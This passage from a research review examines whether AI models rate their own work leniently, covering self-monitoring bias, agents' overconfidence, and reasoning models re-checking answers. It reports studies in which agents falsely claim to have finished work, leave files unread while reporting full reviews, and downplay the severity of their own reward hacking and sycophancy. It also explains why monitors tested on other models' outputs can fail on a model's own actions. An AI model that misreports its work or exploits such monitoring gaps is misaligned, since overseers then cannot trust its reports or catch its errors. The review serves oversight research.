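The pattern is also less clear outside coding. In the 200 computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though none of the models had produced the actions. When rating essays they had not written, seven of ten models were harsher if the text appeared to be their own. Changes ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B. So placing text in the assistant turn does not generally make models more lenient.

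### Explanations for the pattern

GPT-5 could tell its good patches from its bad ones when they appeared in a fresh context, so a knowledge gap cannot explain the coding results. This finding also counts against the explanations that the model lacks the machinery to detect its errors, or that its errors are correlated because it misreads a problem the same way every time. Evaluator noise could lower AUROC and pull extreme ratings towards the middle, but it should affect ratings of another model's patches in the same way.

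If models were lenient because of the text's position or because their training data lacks corrections, they would be lenient towards any text in the assistant turn. In the coding tasks, they showed little leniency towards another model's patch in that position. Either explanation could still apply to the computer-use scenarios. A stricter-sounding fresh-context prompt is not enough to explain the leniency, since it would also lower the ratings of other models' work.

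A commenter on *Self-Attribution Bias* suggested two more possible explanations: that the action appears twice in the input, or that the events leading up to it affect the rating. Repetition should raise the rating of another model's patch just as much. The second explanation is harder to dismiss, because a model that rates a patch in the same turn still has in its input whatever led it to write the patch, including any misleading instructions. Those instructions could cause both the insecure code and its approval. This correlated error would not require the model to trust its own work, and a fresh context would remove it.

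Consistency with the preceding text is a stronger alternative explanation, as it was for Gemma's visible answers. People rarely hand in work and immediately call it broken, so a favourable rating is likely to follow an assistant turn that contains a patch. This would also explain why telling the model "you wrote this" has so little effect in a new conversation, where it has no earlier turn to be consistent with.

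But consistency alone does not explain why it matters who actually wrote the patch, because another model's patch in the assistant turn should create the same pressure. Predictability, which may also drive self-preference, might account for the difference. A model's own patch is usually more predictable than another model's when it follows the prompt that led to it. It should be less predictable in a fresh context, where that prompt no longer comes first. Predictability would then be highest when the model's own patch follows its original prompt, which is also when leniency is strongest.

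Khullar and colleagues argue that a stylistic preference cannot explain their results, because the action is identical in every format. That rules out a preference that depends only on the text, but a text's predictability also depends on what precedes it. Researchers could measure the probability that a model assigns to each patch in each format and check whether it predicts the rise in ratings.

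Self-trust could still explain the leniency if the model recognizes its own work only from the turn and the text together, and ignores or disbelieves a bare statement that it wrote the patch. Disbelief would be reasonable, since the first message of a new conversation has no earlier turn to support the claim. The coding results therefore show that leniency depends on whose work it is, but not that the model is lenient because it believes it wrote the patch.

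### Tasks where stated authorship matters

Statements about authorship do affect ratings in other tasks. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

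Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections after the researchers adjusted for quality and strictness and excluded two judges whose scores barely varied. The researchers then matched selections that each judge had rated about equally and labelled them, sometimes falsely, as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model".

| Real source | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
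|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the average rating by 0.43 points, while the real source made no measurable difference. All ten judges rated work higher when it was labelled as their own, but not always because that label raised the score. Compared with its ratings without labels, GPT-5.5 gave about the same scores to work labelled as its own and lower scores to work labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 gave higher scores to work labelled as its own and roughly the same scores to the rest.

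These results conflict with the coding results less than they seem to. A shift of 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 7 is about 7% of the range, and a shift of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 is 5%. The effects may be similar in size, although one is described as barely moving ratings and the other as shifting them. In a second test, on research proposals rated from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised overall scores by only 0.20 points. It raised ratings for novelty but lowered them for feasibility. Chae and colleagues have not tested tasks with verifiable answers. A label may affect ratings of a story plan's originality more than ratings of a patch, because the code itself contains evidence about its quality.

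Stated authorship also mattered in the two-turn latitude experiment, where Gemma no longer stuck to a visible answer once the prompt attributed it to another model. Kumaran and colleagues apparently left the answer in the assistant turn and told the model that somebody else had given it, whereas in the coding experiments the statement accompanied a patch in the user turn of a new conversation. A statement might be able to cancel an impression of authorship that the conversation has already created, but not create one on its own.

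The tasks also differ. Gemma was deciding whether to keep a single letter, not rating a piece of work, and its prompt described the other model's accuracy as unknown. An experiment could separate these possibilities by keeping a model's own patch in its earlier turn and changing only a sentence about who wrote it.

### Why tests on other systems' outputs overstate self-monitoring

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions by other models or people. Such a test can accurately measure how well the monitor judges those actions but still mislead developers about how well it judges its own. Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even in the formats that presented them as Sonnet 4's own work. A developer who saw only this result might conclude that these formats are harmless and use them for a model that reviews its own patches.

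The error would also make the approval threshold less effective. In the bell-curve example, a threshold that lets through 5% of failing patches when the AUROC is 0.99 lets through 46% when it is 0.89, if the ratings of working patches stay the same. Collecting more actions from other models would not reveal the problem, because it arises only when a model rates its own actions.

The published AUROC values are weaker evidence for the researchers' conclusion than they seem. If the figure caption is right, the comparison between off-policy and on-policy ratings is also a comparison between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. There is no test of GPT-5 rating other models' patches in its own turn. The average rating changes across all pairs of models are better evidence, because they are concentrated where a model rates its own work.

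### Longer tasks and more natural misbehaviour

Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts and datasets are simple. They did not test agents over many turns, or the effect of summarising a long history to fit it into the input. They also had few cases in which models took extremely harmful actions on their own, and it is unclear how strong the bias would be there. In the off-policy computer-use scenarios, models may have realised that the actions were not theirs, which could have hidden some of the bias.

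*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models' own reports of their misbehaviour, including sycophancy, bias and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). Of the 478 reported cases that a separate judge rated as medium or high in severity, the models had described 474 as low. They identified the type of misbehaviour reasonably well, so they were playing down its severity without hiding what they had done. But because the comparison is with a different judge, it cannot show whether the models were lenient towards themselves or had a milder idea of what counts as severe.

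*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a closer comparison using one newer model, Qwen3.6-27B. On five tests, the model answered questions about its own conduct, such as whether it had lied or had changed its ethical judgement to please a user. Its average AUROC was 0.776 when the questions came as a follow-up in the same conversation, and 0.793 when it read the transcript inside a single user message, with questions about "the assistant".

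A fresh context therefore helped by only 0.017, compared with 0.07 to 0.10 in the SWE-bench experiment. The reward-hacking test had only 40 items, so an average difference this small could easily be due to chance. The tasks also differed. The reward-hacking items often involved motives or what the model would have done under another prompt, which the transcript may not show.

Training made a much larger difference. The researchers trained the model to answer questions about its own behaviour in a separate "observer" role and checked its answers against what it actually did. The observer scored 0.907. Ordinary follow-up questions to the assistant also improved, from 0.776 to 0.892, although the training had targeted the observer role. The 0.892 comes from new transcripts by the trained model, whose behaviour may have become easier to judge. But if the improvement mostly reflects better self-reporting,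 a model answers poorly about its own conduct more because of its training than because the conduct was its own.

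## Agents predicting whether they have succeeded

A coding agent may rate its finished patch highly because it trusts the patch, but it may also have been optimistic about the task from the start. Asking for a forecast before the agent starts work helps to separate these explanations. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents for the probability of success before, during and after a task.

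The study used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems whose fixes change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27%, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 22%.

The estimates came from separate agents running on the same model as the agent that did the work. There were four kinds:

- before: the agent read the task and explored the code
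- during: the agent saw the work so far, at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and looked for a sound approach or signs of confusion
- after: the agent reviewed the finished patch
- bug-finding: the agent reviewed the same patch, but the prompt told it that its job was to find problems, such as edge cases and gaps, before giving an estimate

All these agents had read-only access, so none could run the tests. The quantity they estimated was

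P(an agent built on this model succeeds | the information available so far)

The review prompt called the patch "proposed" and did not present it as the reviewer's own, so "self" means only that the same model wrote and reviewed the patch. The reviews also took place in a fresh context, and in the coding experiments on self-attribution bias, a fresh context removed most of the leniency.

### Optimism before any work exists

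Besides AUROC and expected calibration error (ECE), the researchers used the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the forecast for task *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better.

| Model (actual success rate) | Estimate | Average | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
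| GPT-5.2-Codex (35%) | Before | 70% | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| | After | 73% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| | Bug-finding | 61% | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Before | 99% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| | After | 77% | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| | Bug-finding | 62% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) | Before | 64% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| | After | 61% | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| | Bug-finding | 47% | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

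Gemini had the widest gap, solving 22% of the tasks but predicting a 77% success rate after reading its patches. All nine Brier scores are worse than a forecaster would get by giving the model's actual success rate for every task. That forecaster would score 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude.

Overconfidence before a patch exists cannot come from trust in that patch. Seeing the patch raised the average estimate of success by only three points for GPT, and lowered it by three for Claude and 22 for Gemini. Most of the overconfidence could therefore be general optimism, although once there is a patch to read, trust in it might replace some of that optimism.

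The models could still be overestimating their own abilities. They could also be underestimating the tasks, since a clear description can hide how much the tests require. To find out which, researchers would have to ask each model to forecast another model's success on the same tasks.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that stated confidence exceeded the success rate with all three methods it tested. It suggests that an agent that has committed to an action has an incentive to justify it, which is an explanation closer to self-trust. The paper cites Kaddour and colleagues' result as matching its own, but their agents were just as overconfident before any of them had committed to an action.

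### Weaker discrimination after the work

For all three models, estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews made after it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% confidence interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after it (0.46 to 0.70). Claude's was 0.64 before (0.49 to 0.78) and 0.55 after (0.42 to 0.67). Kaddour and colleagues find the consistency across models suggestive. But if timing made no difference, three independent comparisons would all favour the earlier estimate one time in eight, and these three were not independent because they used the same 100 tasks.

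If the difference is real, it needs explaining, because the reviewer had the patch as well as the description and the code. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the fix depended on an exact name inside Chromium, which it could not look up. The reviewer saw a patch whose logic looked sensible and estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

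An agent's estimate before it starts a task can only reflect how hard the task looks, while a review can also reflect how well the attempt went. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, separated these two abilities by having a small agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task several times. After training that rewarded accurate forecasts, the agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task.

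Kaddour and colleagues had one attempt per model on each task, so their AUROC mixes the ability to judge how hard a task is with the ability to judge whether an attempt succeeded. Their result would make sense if the agents could judge difficulty a little, could barely judge attempts, and gave less weight to difficulty once they had a patch to read.

A reviewer might neglect the difficulty of the task because it trusts its own model's work, or because it finds any coherent patch persuasive. To distinguish these explanations, each model would have to estimate the chance of success before and after the work, for its own attempts and for another model's. If self-trust is the cause, the reviewer's ability to tell successful attempts from failed ones should fall mainly when it reads its own model's patches. If plausible text is the cause, that ability should fall about equally for both models'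 patches.

### Reviewing another model's patches

Kaddour and colleagues made part of this comparison. They had GPT and Gemini review each other's finished patches, using a sample of only 25, but they don't report either model's forecasts of whether the other would succeed, made before the work began. The table shows the average estimates.

| Reviewer | GPT's patches | Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
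| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

GPT's estimates were 23 points higher for its own patches, which the researchers call self-preference. But Gemini also preferred GPT's patches, by 19 points, and GPT solved more of the tasks. The check that Gabriel Wu proposed for agents' ratings cancels out differences in patch quality and reviewer strictness. Applied to these averages, it gives

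½(74 + 72) − ½(91 + 51) = 2 percentage points

With a sample of 25, an average leniency of two points is indistinguishable from zero. The reviewers were also no worse at judging their own model's patches than the other model's. GPT's AUROC was 0.55 on its own patches and 0.39 on Gemini's, while Gemini's was 0.57 on its own and 0.55 on GPT's. The reviewers were overconfident in all four combinations, which supports the researchers' conclusion that self-preference cannot explain their main finding.

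There is better evidence that plausible text misleads reviewers regardless of who wrote it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents in simulated customer service. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent's last message claimed success. Five judge models, four of which had not done any of the tasks, then read a sample of the conversations. Their AUROC for separating these false claims from real successes never exceeded 0.65, even when they had the full task specification. Conversations with confident wording scored 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task had succeeded.

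Advani selected the failures for their confident wording, so the judges faced unusually difficult cases. But the conversations contained usable clues, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

Newer models are similarly lenient. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 patches from public agent submissions, without telling them who wrote the patches. Unlike the reviewers in Kaddour and colleagues, these models could write and run their own tests. Each model still accepted at least 45% of the 55 wrong patches at every effort setting.

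These patches had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so they were also hard cases. For 32 of the 55, the original problem report may not require what the failing test checks, so accepting some of them may have been reasonable. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a review tool. The team preregistered only the Opus experiment.

### Doubt during the work

Halfway through a task there is plenty of the model's own work to trust, but confidence fell as the work went on.

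| Model | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Three-quarters of the way through the tasks, Claude was underconfident: its average estimate of success was below the 27% of tasks it solved. A model that trusted its own output in any form should not have lost confidence as that output accumulated. However, the loss of confidence was a poor guide to the outcome. Average estimates for successes and failures stayed within five points of each other, and Claude's fell slightly further on tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on those it failed (38 points).

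Confidence was higher still when a reviewer saw the finished patch without the steps that led to it. This is consistent with the reviewer being persuaded by plausible text, because a finished patch looks tidier than the false starts. But the difference could also come from the prompts, since only the prompt used during the work asked about signs of confusion, a question that encourages doubt.

### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

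The bug-finding prompt gave the best calibration for all three models. It lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. One patch that failed, for the book catalogue Open Library, added a missing identifier to the list of fields to fetch. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that another function would still leave the field out of the results, and gave it 25%.

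But when most patches fail, a prompt that lowers every estimate will improve calibration even if the reviewer finds no errors. So Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the estimates fell for working patches and for failing ones.

| Model | Fall for working patches | Fall for failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

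GPT's estimates fell for good and bad patches alike, and its AUROC did not improve. An ordinary statistical correction, fitted to known outcomes, reduced its ECE to 0.01, far lower than the prompt did. Since GPT's reviews barely separated good patches from bad, the corrected estimates are probably all close to 35%. They would be right on average but would help little in deciding which patches to check.

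For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell more on failing patches than on passing ones, as expected if the reviewers were finding real bugs. Neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09).

The prompt also made reviews longer, averaging 23.4 steps instead of 12.7, and more than doubled their cost. Some of the gain may come from this extra work. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, with nothing else changed. A fair test of the bug-finding prompt would give the ordinary reviewer the same number of steps.

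### Optimism in research and data analysis

Longer projects give agents more chances to notice that something is wrong. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents five AI research problems from published papers, with the data and earlier methods but not the papers' own solutions. An agent running on GPT-5 beat the best earlier method in one of 15 runs.

In a reinforcement learning project, an agent wrote "Returns should improve substantially" when the returns (scores, where higher is better) were near zero. It later described its system as in a "strong state" with an average return of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the earlier method. Each optimistic statement followed a code change or the start of a new job, before the agent had any results from it.

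In this run, the researchers had given the agent a short description of the method that succeeded in the original paper, so it had some reason to be optimistic about the approach. The problem was in the implementation, where the component meant to generate training data never produced any. The agent overlooked evidence that its code was not working. It may have trusted the code, trusted the researchers' hint or monitored the run poorly.

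In another project, Claude Code, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, checked a training log at least six times, though the log had stopped updating almost eight hours before the first check. The agent noticed this but suggested that the output might be waiting in a buffer, when training had actually crashed. Agents also made the opposite mistake. One took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes without waiting for them to finish. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe overconfidence as frequent but don't give a rate. None of their examples compares how an agent judges its own project with how it judges another agent's.

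*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence more systematically. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex answered yes/no questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). The researchers repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that should not matter, such as adding irrelevant columns, and did the same with shuffled data, which contained no real relationships.

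A supervising agent then read each analysis and its code and estimated how many of 100 reruns, with slightly different but reasonable decisions, would give a more positive answer. If the agent understood how stable the conclusions were, its estimates should follow the share of actual reruns that gave a more positive answer. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relationship, was 0.34 on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

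The supervisor's weakness was hedging rather than overconfidence, with most of its estimates between 30 and 70. An estimate of 50 for every analysis would be roughly right on average, because a typical run has about as many others above it as below it, but it would not identify the unusual conclusions. A separate agent did the assessing, so this is not a pure test of self-assessment, but it shows that a reviewer can judge work poorly without being too favourable to it.

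### False reports of finished work

Later studies of newer agents have examined what the agents claim to have done, which is easier to check than a probability. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files small enough to fit in their input. In 67.9% of the runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed in its report to have done a full review or didn't mention that it had left anything unread.

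Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found that 37.24% of 435 work reports from real programming sessions contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support (*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*). They also analysed 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem, and found that 69.3% overstated the success of the task.

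An agent can falsely report success without being lenient towards its own work. It may say the work is complete because such reports usually follow a task, without judging the work at all. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards reports that look successful, because graders often cannot tell whether the agent did the work, but they did not test this.

In a test of delegation, Claude models that had to pass much of the reading to other agents covered more files, but a larger share of the reviews that remained incomplete had misleading reports. Trust in their own reading cannot easily explain that increase, because other agents did much of the reading.

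## Reasoning models that re-check their answers

Reasoning models often interrupt their reasoning with remarks such as "Wait, let me check", and they have almost no blind spot for planted errors. Training models to reason at length might therefore have taught them to review their own work, a habit earlier models lacked. A better test is what these models do after reaching their own answer, because any mistake in it is one they made themselves.

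### How often a re-check changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied eight open reasoning models, from small ones to the full-size DeepSeek-R1. Each model wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics sets. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, read the solutions line by line and marked every line that gave a possible final answer. This required understanding what the problem asked for, but not solving it. People who checked 426 of these answers judged that gpt-oss-120b had extracted 94% of them correctly.

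The researchers treated everything after the first candidate answer as reflection and compared each candidate with the next. If a model writes 12, then 12 again, then 15, and 15 is right, it has made one confirmatory step and one corrective step. Over 90% of the steps were confirmatory, in which the model repeated a right answer or the same wrong one. Corrective steps, from a wrong answer to a right one, usually made up less than 2%. Reflection used 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and added 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

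### Why frequent confirmation does not show self-trust

Many of the models' first answers were right, and a good reviewer would confirm those, so these figures alone don't show that the models trust their first answers too much.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right at the first attempt. It then re-checks everything, keeps all 900 right answers, repairs 20 of the 100 wrong ones and repeats the other 80. Only 2% of its re-checks are corrective, yet it has caught a fifth of its errors. A perfect reviewer would make corrections in only 10% of cases. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers and *r* is the share of errors that the model repairs, then

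share of corrective changes = (1 − *a*) × *r*

A low share can therefore come from a high *a*, a low *r* or both, and only *r* measures how well the model catches its errors. Counting every step also makes corrections look rarer. If a model corrects a wrong answer and then confirms the new one four times, it has fixed its only error, but only one of its five steps counts as a correction.

Another experiment by Kang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of *r*. They stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as it produced a candidate answer and compared its accuracy with that of full reasoning. The last column of the table, calculated from the other two, shows the reduction in errors with full reasoning.

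| Problem set | Stopped at the first answer | Full reasoning | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 94.4% | 97.4% | 54% |
| AMC | 90.0% | 93.0% | 30% |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 82.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2025 | 65.0% | 70.8% | 17% |
| Olympiad Bench | 76.9% | 80.2% | 14% |
| Average | 80.9% | 84.7% | 20% |

The average matches the invented example by coincidence. The estimates may be somewhat high, because a small detector model decided when to stop and may sometimes have stopped too early. Still, re-checking seems to have removed about half of the errors on the easiest set and less than a fifth on the hardest ones. A gap in ability would produce this pattern, since a model that can barely solve a problem is unlikely to notice a flaw in its solution. Self-trust doesn't obviously explain why the share of errors removed would depend on difficulty.

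*REIN* (2026) trained a model to reflect on a draft answer and to abstain when the draft seems unreliable. The model corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and spoiled 22 of 2,454 right ones (0.9%). The corrected drafts were only 2.6% of all drafts. The model also gave no substantive answer in 262 cases, mostly after wrong or unreliable drafts, so it probably detected more errors than it corrected.

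A repair rate of 11% or 20% is low, but it does not show that the model would do better with errors it did not make. To test that, researchers would have to put another model's wrong answers, matched for difficulty, at the same point in the reasoning.

### What models learn from examples of reflection

Kang and colleagues tested what reflection contributes to training by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, keeping the total amount of text the same. Training on the traces with the most reflection gave 4.05 points more accuracy than training on those with the least. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later changes of answer for only 0.3.

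The researchers also tested whether training on examples of successful correction helps models correct their errors. For about 6,000 problems, they had two traces by Qwen3-8B, one that corrected a wrong answer and one that only confirmed a right one. They built five training sets, with corrective traces making up anywhere from none to all of each set. The share made no clear difference. After a wrong candidate answer, the fine-tuned models' next candidate was right 3.6% to 5.9% of the time, with no upward trend as the share increased.

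This seems to conflict with Tsui's result in *Self-Correction Bench*, where fine-tuning on reasoning traces greatly reduced the blind spot. But even the training set without corrections consisted of long traces full of re-checking. Both results are consistent with such traces teaching a model to re-check its work, though this is evidently not enough to make it find many more of its own errors.

### Making the same mistake again

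Correlated errors may also cause re-checking to fail. Shen and Yao (2026) looked for them in several ways, mainly with Qwen3 models, in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*.

The researchers sampled 20 answers to each multiple-choice question and picked out the questions where the most common answer was wrong. On these questions, the wrong answers clustered on one option far more than they would have if spread evenly, and often they were all the same. Clustering was stronger in larger models and in reasoning models. Part of the clustering comes from the selection, because a question qualified only if its most common answer was wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others to any solver.

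Clustering limits what a model can gain by answering repeatedly and taking a vote. Shen and Yao describe this with a "truth margin":

Δ = *p* − κ(1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the chance that an answer is right, and κ is the share of wrong answers that fall on the most popular wrong option. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If 90% of its wrong answers agree, the popular wrong option gets 54% of the votes and Δ is −0.14, so taking more samples makes the wrong result more certain. If only half agree, that option gets 30%, Δ is +0.10, and more samples help. Sampling the same model again changes neither *p* nor κ.

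The researchers also asked models for an immediate answer and then had them solve the same question with full reasoning.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B: wrong at first | Same wrong answer after reasoning | Qwen3-Next-80B: wrong at first | Same wrong answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 52.3% | 26.2% | 41.4% | 32.4% |
| DetectBench (finding clues in a text) | 43.5% | 35.5% | 39.1% | 34.9% |
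| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 42.0% | 61.9% | 37.5% | 58.7% |

The models repeated between 26% and 62% of their wrong first answers. The rates for MuSR are high partly because its questions have few options. A random guess would repeat the earlier mistake a third of the time with three options, compared with a tenth of the time with ten, as in MMLU-Pro. In some of the remaining cases, the models switched to a different wrong answer.

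Reasoning still raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 47.7% to 71.4%. On MuSR, accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%, and 52 of the 80 answers that were wrong after reasoning were the same as the model's first answers. The description suggests that the model did not see its first answer while it reasoned. If so, it made the same errors again rather than keeping them because it trusted its earlier text.

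### Choosing between an earlier and a later answer

Shen and Yao then had Qwen3-8B choose between two of its own answers. One came from partway through its reasoning, when it was already confident, and the other from the end. They used only questions on which the two answers differed, removed any label showing which was which, and balanced the order.

The model chose the later answer in 97.7% of cases on MuSR and 95.1% on MMLU-Pro. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer 0% of the time on MuSR and 6.7% on MMLU-Pro. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 18 such cases on MuSR and 15 on MMLU-Pro, but the pattern is too strong to be chance. The model's average confidence in its wrong choices rounded to 100%.

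Authorship is a poor explanation for this preference, though it could look like the model trusting its own conclusion. The model wasn't told that it had written either candidate. Even if it recognised its own style, it had written both, so leniency towards its own text should have helped both equally. The preference must come from some difference between the candidates, such as length or completeness.

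Other models had the same preference. A panel of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini read both reasoning traces in full and chose the later answer in 93.0% of cases on MuSR and 91.8% on MMLU-Pro. When the panel read summaries of about equal length instead, the figures fell to 69.8% and 61.7%. Length and detail therefore explain much of the effect, whichever model judges.

Preferring a finished argument to one that stops midway is often sensible. When exactly one answer was right, it was the later one in about 26 of 41 cases on MMLU-Pro but only about 16 of 34 on MuSR, where preferring it gave no advantage. Equalising the length did not clearly improve the panel's choices. Its accuracy rose from 47.1% to 50.0% on MuSR but fell from 73.2% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro.

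### Asking different models to solve the question

Since other models can also be swayed by a long argument, Shen and Yao's remedy does not show them the argument. They call it disagreement-triggered independent arbitration, and it works as follows:

1. Compare the model's answer from partway through its reasoning with its final answer. If they agree, or if the model was never confident enough to give an earlier answer, return the final answer.
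2. If they differ, ask three other models to solve the question without seeing either answer or one another's work.
3. If at least two of the three agree on a new answer, return that. Otherwise return whichever original answer has more support.

The three solvers, which were the same models as in the panel, stepped in on about 17% of questions. Average accuracy over seven datasets rose from 70.8% to 73.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 72.5% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B, using about 2.6 times as many tokens. The largest reported improvement was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where Qwen3-4B gained 8.6 points. The method cannot have caused a gain that large, because the solvers stepped in on only 2% of those questions. The baseline may come from a separate run. Without this dataset, the average gains are 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.5 for Qwen3-8B.

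Using different models mattered more than making extra attempts. When three new samples from Qwen3-8B replaced the outside solvers, accuracy on the disputed questions fell from 55.8% to 51.2% on MuSR and from 54.7% to 24.5% on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several passages. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, a similar test, it fell from 53.8% (14 right answers) to 19.2% (5).

Independence may not be the only reason the outside solvers helped, because some of them are much larger than the 4B and 8B models they helped and probably know more. With the same solvers, Qwen3-Next-80B gained 2.5 points on MuSR (about five questions) and 1.1 on MMLU-Pro (about four). These gains suggest that different models can help even a strong one, but they are small. The method also does nothing about an error that the model makes early and keeps to the end, because the two answers then agree.

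### Recovering from a bad line of reasoning

Noticing a mistake when asked about it is a different ability from recovering from it while reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested both in versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The tests used four kinds of unhelpful thought: empty rambling, a solution to an unrelated question, a solution to a slightly altered question, and a wrong solution to the right question.

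When asked directly, most models could tell that the first three kinds of thought were unhelpful. They were much worse at recognising wrong solutions, and were better at solving the same questions from scratch than at telling that a solution was wrong. The researchers then placed each thought inside the model's own reasoning and let it continue. Accuracy fell with every kind of thought, by as much as 92% of its original level. Models often failed to recover even from unrelated thoughts, which the larger models had identified almost perfectly.

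A close reading of 30 failures by the 70B model helps explain this, because it shows that a model can re-check its work often without checking the part that is wrong. In each failure, the model's reasoning began with a short opening from a solution to an unrelated question. The model continued with the wrong topic in 28 of them. In 29, it paused at least once to reconsider, but it checked only details within that line of reasoning and never noticed that it was answering the wrong question.

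Telling the models to look for mistakes changed accuracy very little. Adding "But wait, let me think again" raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points for wrong solutions and for full solutions to altered questions, but accuracy still reached at most about half of its normal level. The models' tendency to continue existing text is enough to explain these failures, without assuming that they trust their own work. The thoughts they were given came from other runs or other models.

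d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for spontaneous changes of strategy, mostly in small models that they had trained themselves. Only 6.3% of more than a million traces contained one. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of the traces with a change and 32.7% of those without. Much of this gap arises because models change strategy more often on hard problems. After the researchers allowed for the problem and the sampling temperature, about 8 points remained. A change of strategy may often be a sign that an attempt is already going badly.

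Prompting the same model to reconsider its finished answer raised its accuracy on mathematics from 32.2% to 40.6%. The counts imply that it corrected about 23% of its wrong answers and made about 23% of its right ones wrong. Accuracy rose because the model started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 90% right would lose about 18 percentage points.

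### Reasoning without new information

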